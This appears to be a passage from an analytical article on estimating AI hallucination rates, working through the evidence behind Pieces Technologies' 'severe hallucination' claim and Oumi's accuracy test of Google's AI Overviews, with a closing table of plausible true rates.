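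Rechecking every flag and a random sample of the unflagged sentences, as described earlier, would take little work here. If reviewers reread the 191 flagged sentences and 1,000 unflagged ones, confirmed all 191 flags and found no further hallucinations, the hallucination rate in these notes would be between 1.5 and 1.8 percent.

That result would be precise for this field and would take fewer than 1,200 careful rereadings, but it would apply only to the models, prompts and consultations in the study.

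### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General investigated, concluded that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and may have misled hospitals, and announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figures it advertises.

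The settlement did not establish the true rate, but we can work out what evidence the claim would need. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, or 0.001 percent, a checker whose flags went straight into the count would need a specificity above 99.999 percent to avoid producing more false alarms than there are severe errors. Keeping false alarms to a tenth of the measured rate, the threshold at which Pinterest starts to consider a correction, would require a specificity of 99.9999 percent. A checker with *HalluPeer*'s false-positive rate of 0.3 percent would raise about 300 false alarms in every 100,000 summaries.

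No study described so far has measured a specificity anywhere near that high. To show that a checker's false-positive rate is below 1 in 100,000, an evaluator would need about 300,000 summaries known to be free of severe errors, and the checker would have to flag none of them.

People could read the summaries instead. By the rule of three, they would need to read about 300,000 without finding a severe error. Niwa and colleagues paid $7.50 to check one claim, and at that price per summary the reading would cost $2.25 million. Checking a whole patient summary would surely cost more. The result would also be valid only if the readers rarely missed a severe error.

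Combining a machine with human review makes the test affordable:

1. Plant 100 severe errors in real summaries. If the machine catches all of them, its sensitivity is at least 97 percent, with 95 percent confidence.
2. Run the machine on about 310,000 ordinary summaries. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it flags about 3,100.
3. Have doctors review every flag. If none is a severe error, the rate is below about 1 in 100,000.

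At $7.50 per flag, the review costs about $23,000. The result then depends mainly on the machine's sensitivity, so the planted errors have to be at least as hard to catch as the real ones. If the machine caught only half of the real errors, the same clean result would show only that the rate is below about 2 in 100,000.

A system whose true rate was half the advertised limit would usually fail this test, because the doctors would have only about a 22 percent chance of finding no severe errors. To pass reliably, a company would have to test many more summaries or have a system with a much lower rate than it advertises.

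Doctors would also have to agree on what "severe" means. If one summary in 10,000 contained an error that some doctors called severe and others minor, these borderline cases would outnumber the advertised severe errors by ten to one. A stricter or looser definition could change the rate more than any improvement to the software, which is a good reason to require companies to publish their definitions.

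### Google's AI Overviews

At a rate of 9 percent, label errors matter less, but they can still account for a large part of the result. At the request of *The New York Times*, the AI start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers at the top of search results. It ran the questions from SimpleQA through Google Search and had a language model compare each overview with the benchmark's official answer. The newspaper's article, which the *Miami Herald* republished as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, gives an accuracy of 85 percent in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Both tests covered 4,326 searches.

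Google replied that the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions do not resemble what people search for.

The first objection is partly right. A wrong official answer can make a correct overview look wrong, or hide a real error if the overview repeats the same wrong answer. If a share e of the official answers is wrong and the judge otherwise makes no mistakes, the true error rate is within e of the measured 9 percent.

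Oumi points out that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on SimpleQA Verified, Google's cleaned version, differ by no more than about 3 percentage points. That gap understates the share of official answers that are wrong, because a wrong official answer lowers a model's score only when the model would otherwise have been right. Google's test found that Gemini 3 without search was wrong 28 percent of the time. If it is right on the other 72 percent, a gap of 3 points implies that about 4 percent of the official answers are wrong. AI Overviews are right much more often, so wrong official answers would account for nearly 4 of the 9 points.

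On this estimate, the error rate of AI Overviews is about 5 percent instead of 9. If some overviews copied the benchmark's mistakes, the rate would be higher, up to about 13 percent. It could also be lower than 5 percent, because Haas and colleagues made the cleaned version harder by dropping questions that leading models found easy. That would offset part of the score gain from correcting the answers, so more than 4 percent of the original answers may be wrong.

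Wrong official answers would have to affect about 9 percent of the questions to explain all the apparent errors. That is conceivable, since Haas and colleagues removed 12 percent of the questions for ambiguity or conflicting sources in one late round of cleaning. But some of the errors are certainly real. One AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, although a newspaper reported the opening in May 1986. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes another that named the wrong river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, even though Google had found a tourism website with the right one.

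Google's improvement looks larger after correcting for the benchmark's mistakes. The measured error rate fell from 15 to 9 percent, a reduction of 40 percent. If wrong official answers account for about 4 points of both rates, the true rate fell from about 11 to 5 percent, a reduction of more than half.

The judge's own errors are harder to assess. Oumi names GPT-5 as the judge of correctness in one place and GPT-4 in another, and says that a person checked a small sample of the judge's verdicts. It gives error rates only for HallOumi, its own model, which separately judged whether the cited web pages supported each overview. On 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi had a false-positive rate of 0 percent and a false-negative rate of about 3 percent. Matching a short answer to an official one is much easier than checking facts on the web, so the correctness judge probably adds less error than the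 benchmark does. A false-positive rate of 1 percent for that judge would still account for about one of the 9 points.

Google's second objection is more serious. OpenAI included a question in SimpleQA only if at least one model had failed on it during screening, as The Decoder notes, so the questions are harder than typical searches. Correcting the labels would not make a model's error rate on these questions a valid estimate of its error rate on ordinary ones.

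The newspaper claims that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The arithmetic is correct, since 9 percent of 5 trillion searches a year is about 51 million an hour. But the claim assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and that ordinary searches are as difficult as SimpleQA questions. With the corrected rate of 5 percent, the figure would still be about 29 million an hour under the same two assumptions.

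The test could also understate how many falsehoods the overviews contain, because Oumi's accuracy figure covers only the answer to the question, not the overview's other claims. The cited web pages supported only 67 percent of all claims in the overviews. Some of the remaining third may be true, since a true statement can have a bad citation, but this test cannot show how many.

### The range left for each figure

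The table gives the true rates that remain possible in each case, ignoring sampling error. All rows except the last two assume that the checker caught at least half of the falsehoods.

| Reported figure | Who labelled | Reference | Reported rate | What is known of s and f | Possible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, public biographies | o3 | Web search | 1.0% | f at most 1.0%, s unknown | 0–2.0% |
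| GPT-5, ChatGPT conversations | Automatic grader | Web search | 4.5% | 75% agreement with people on an unknown mix of claims | 0–9% |
| Vectara, best of four leading developers | Vectara's classifier | Supplied document | 6.5% | f at most 6.5%, s unknown | 0–13% |
| Asgari and colleagues, clinical notes | Doctors | Consultation | 1.47% | f at most 1.47%, s unknown | 0–2.9% |
| Pieces, severe errors | The company | Patient records | Below 0.001% | Uncorrected flags would need f below 0.001% | No limit without s |
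| Google's AI Overviews | Language model, for Oumi | SimpleQA's official answers | 9% | About 4% of official answers may be wrong | About 5–13% |

Evans and colleagues give the example of a system that produces one negligent falsehood per 1,000 inputs. That rate would fall well inside most of these ranges, and so would a rate many times higher. A certifier who wanted to tell the two apart could start by rechecking the flagged claims, because in every case except Google's and Pieces', the lower limit is zero only because nobody has published such a recheck.
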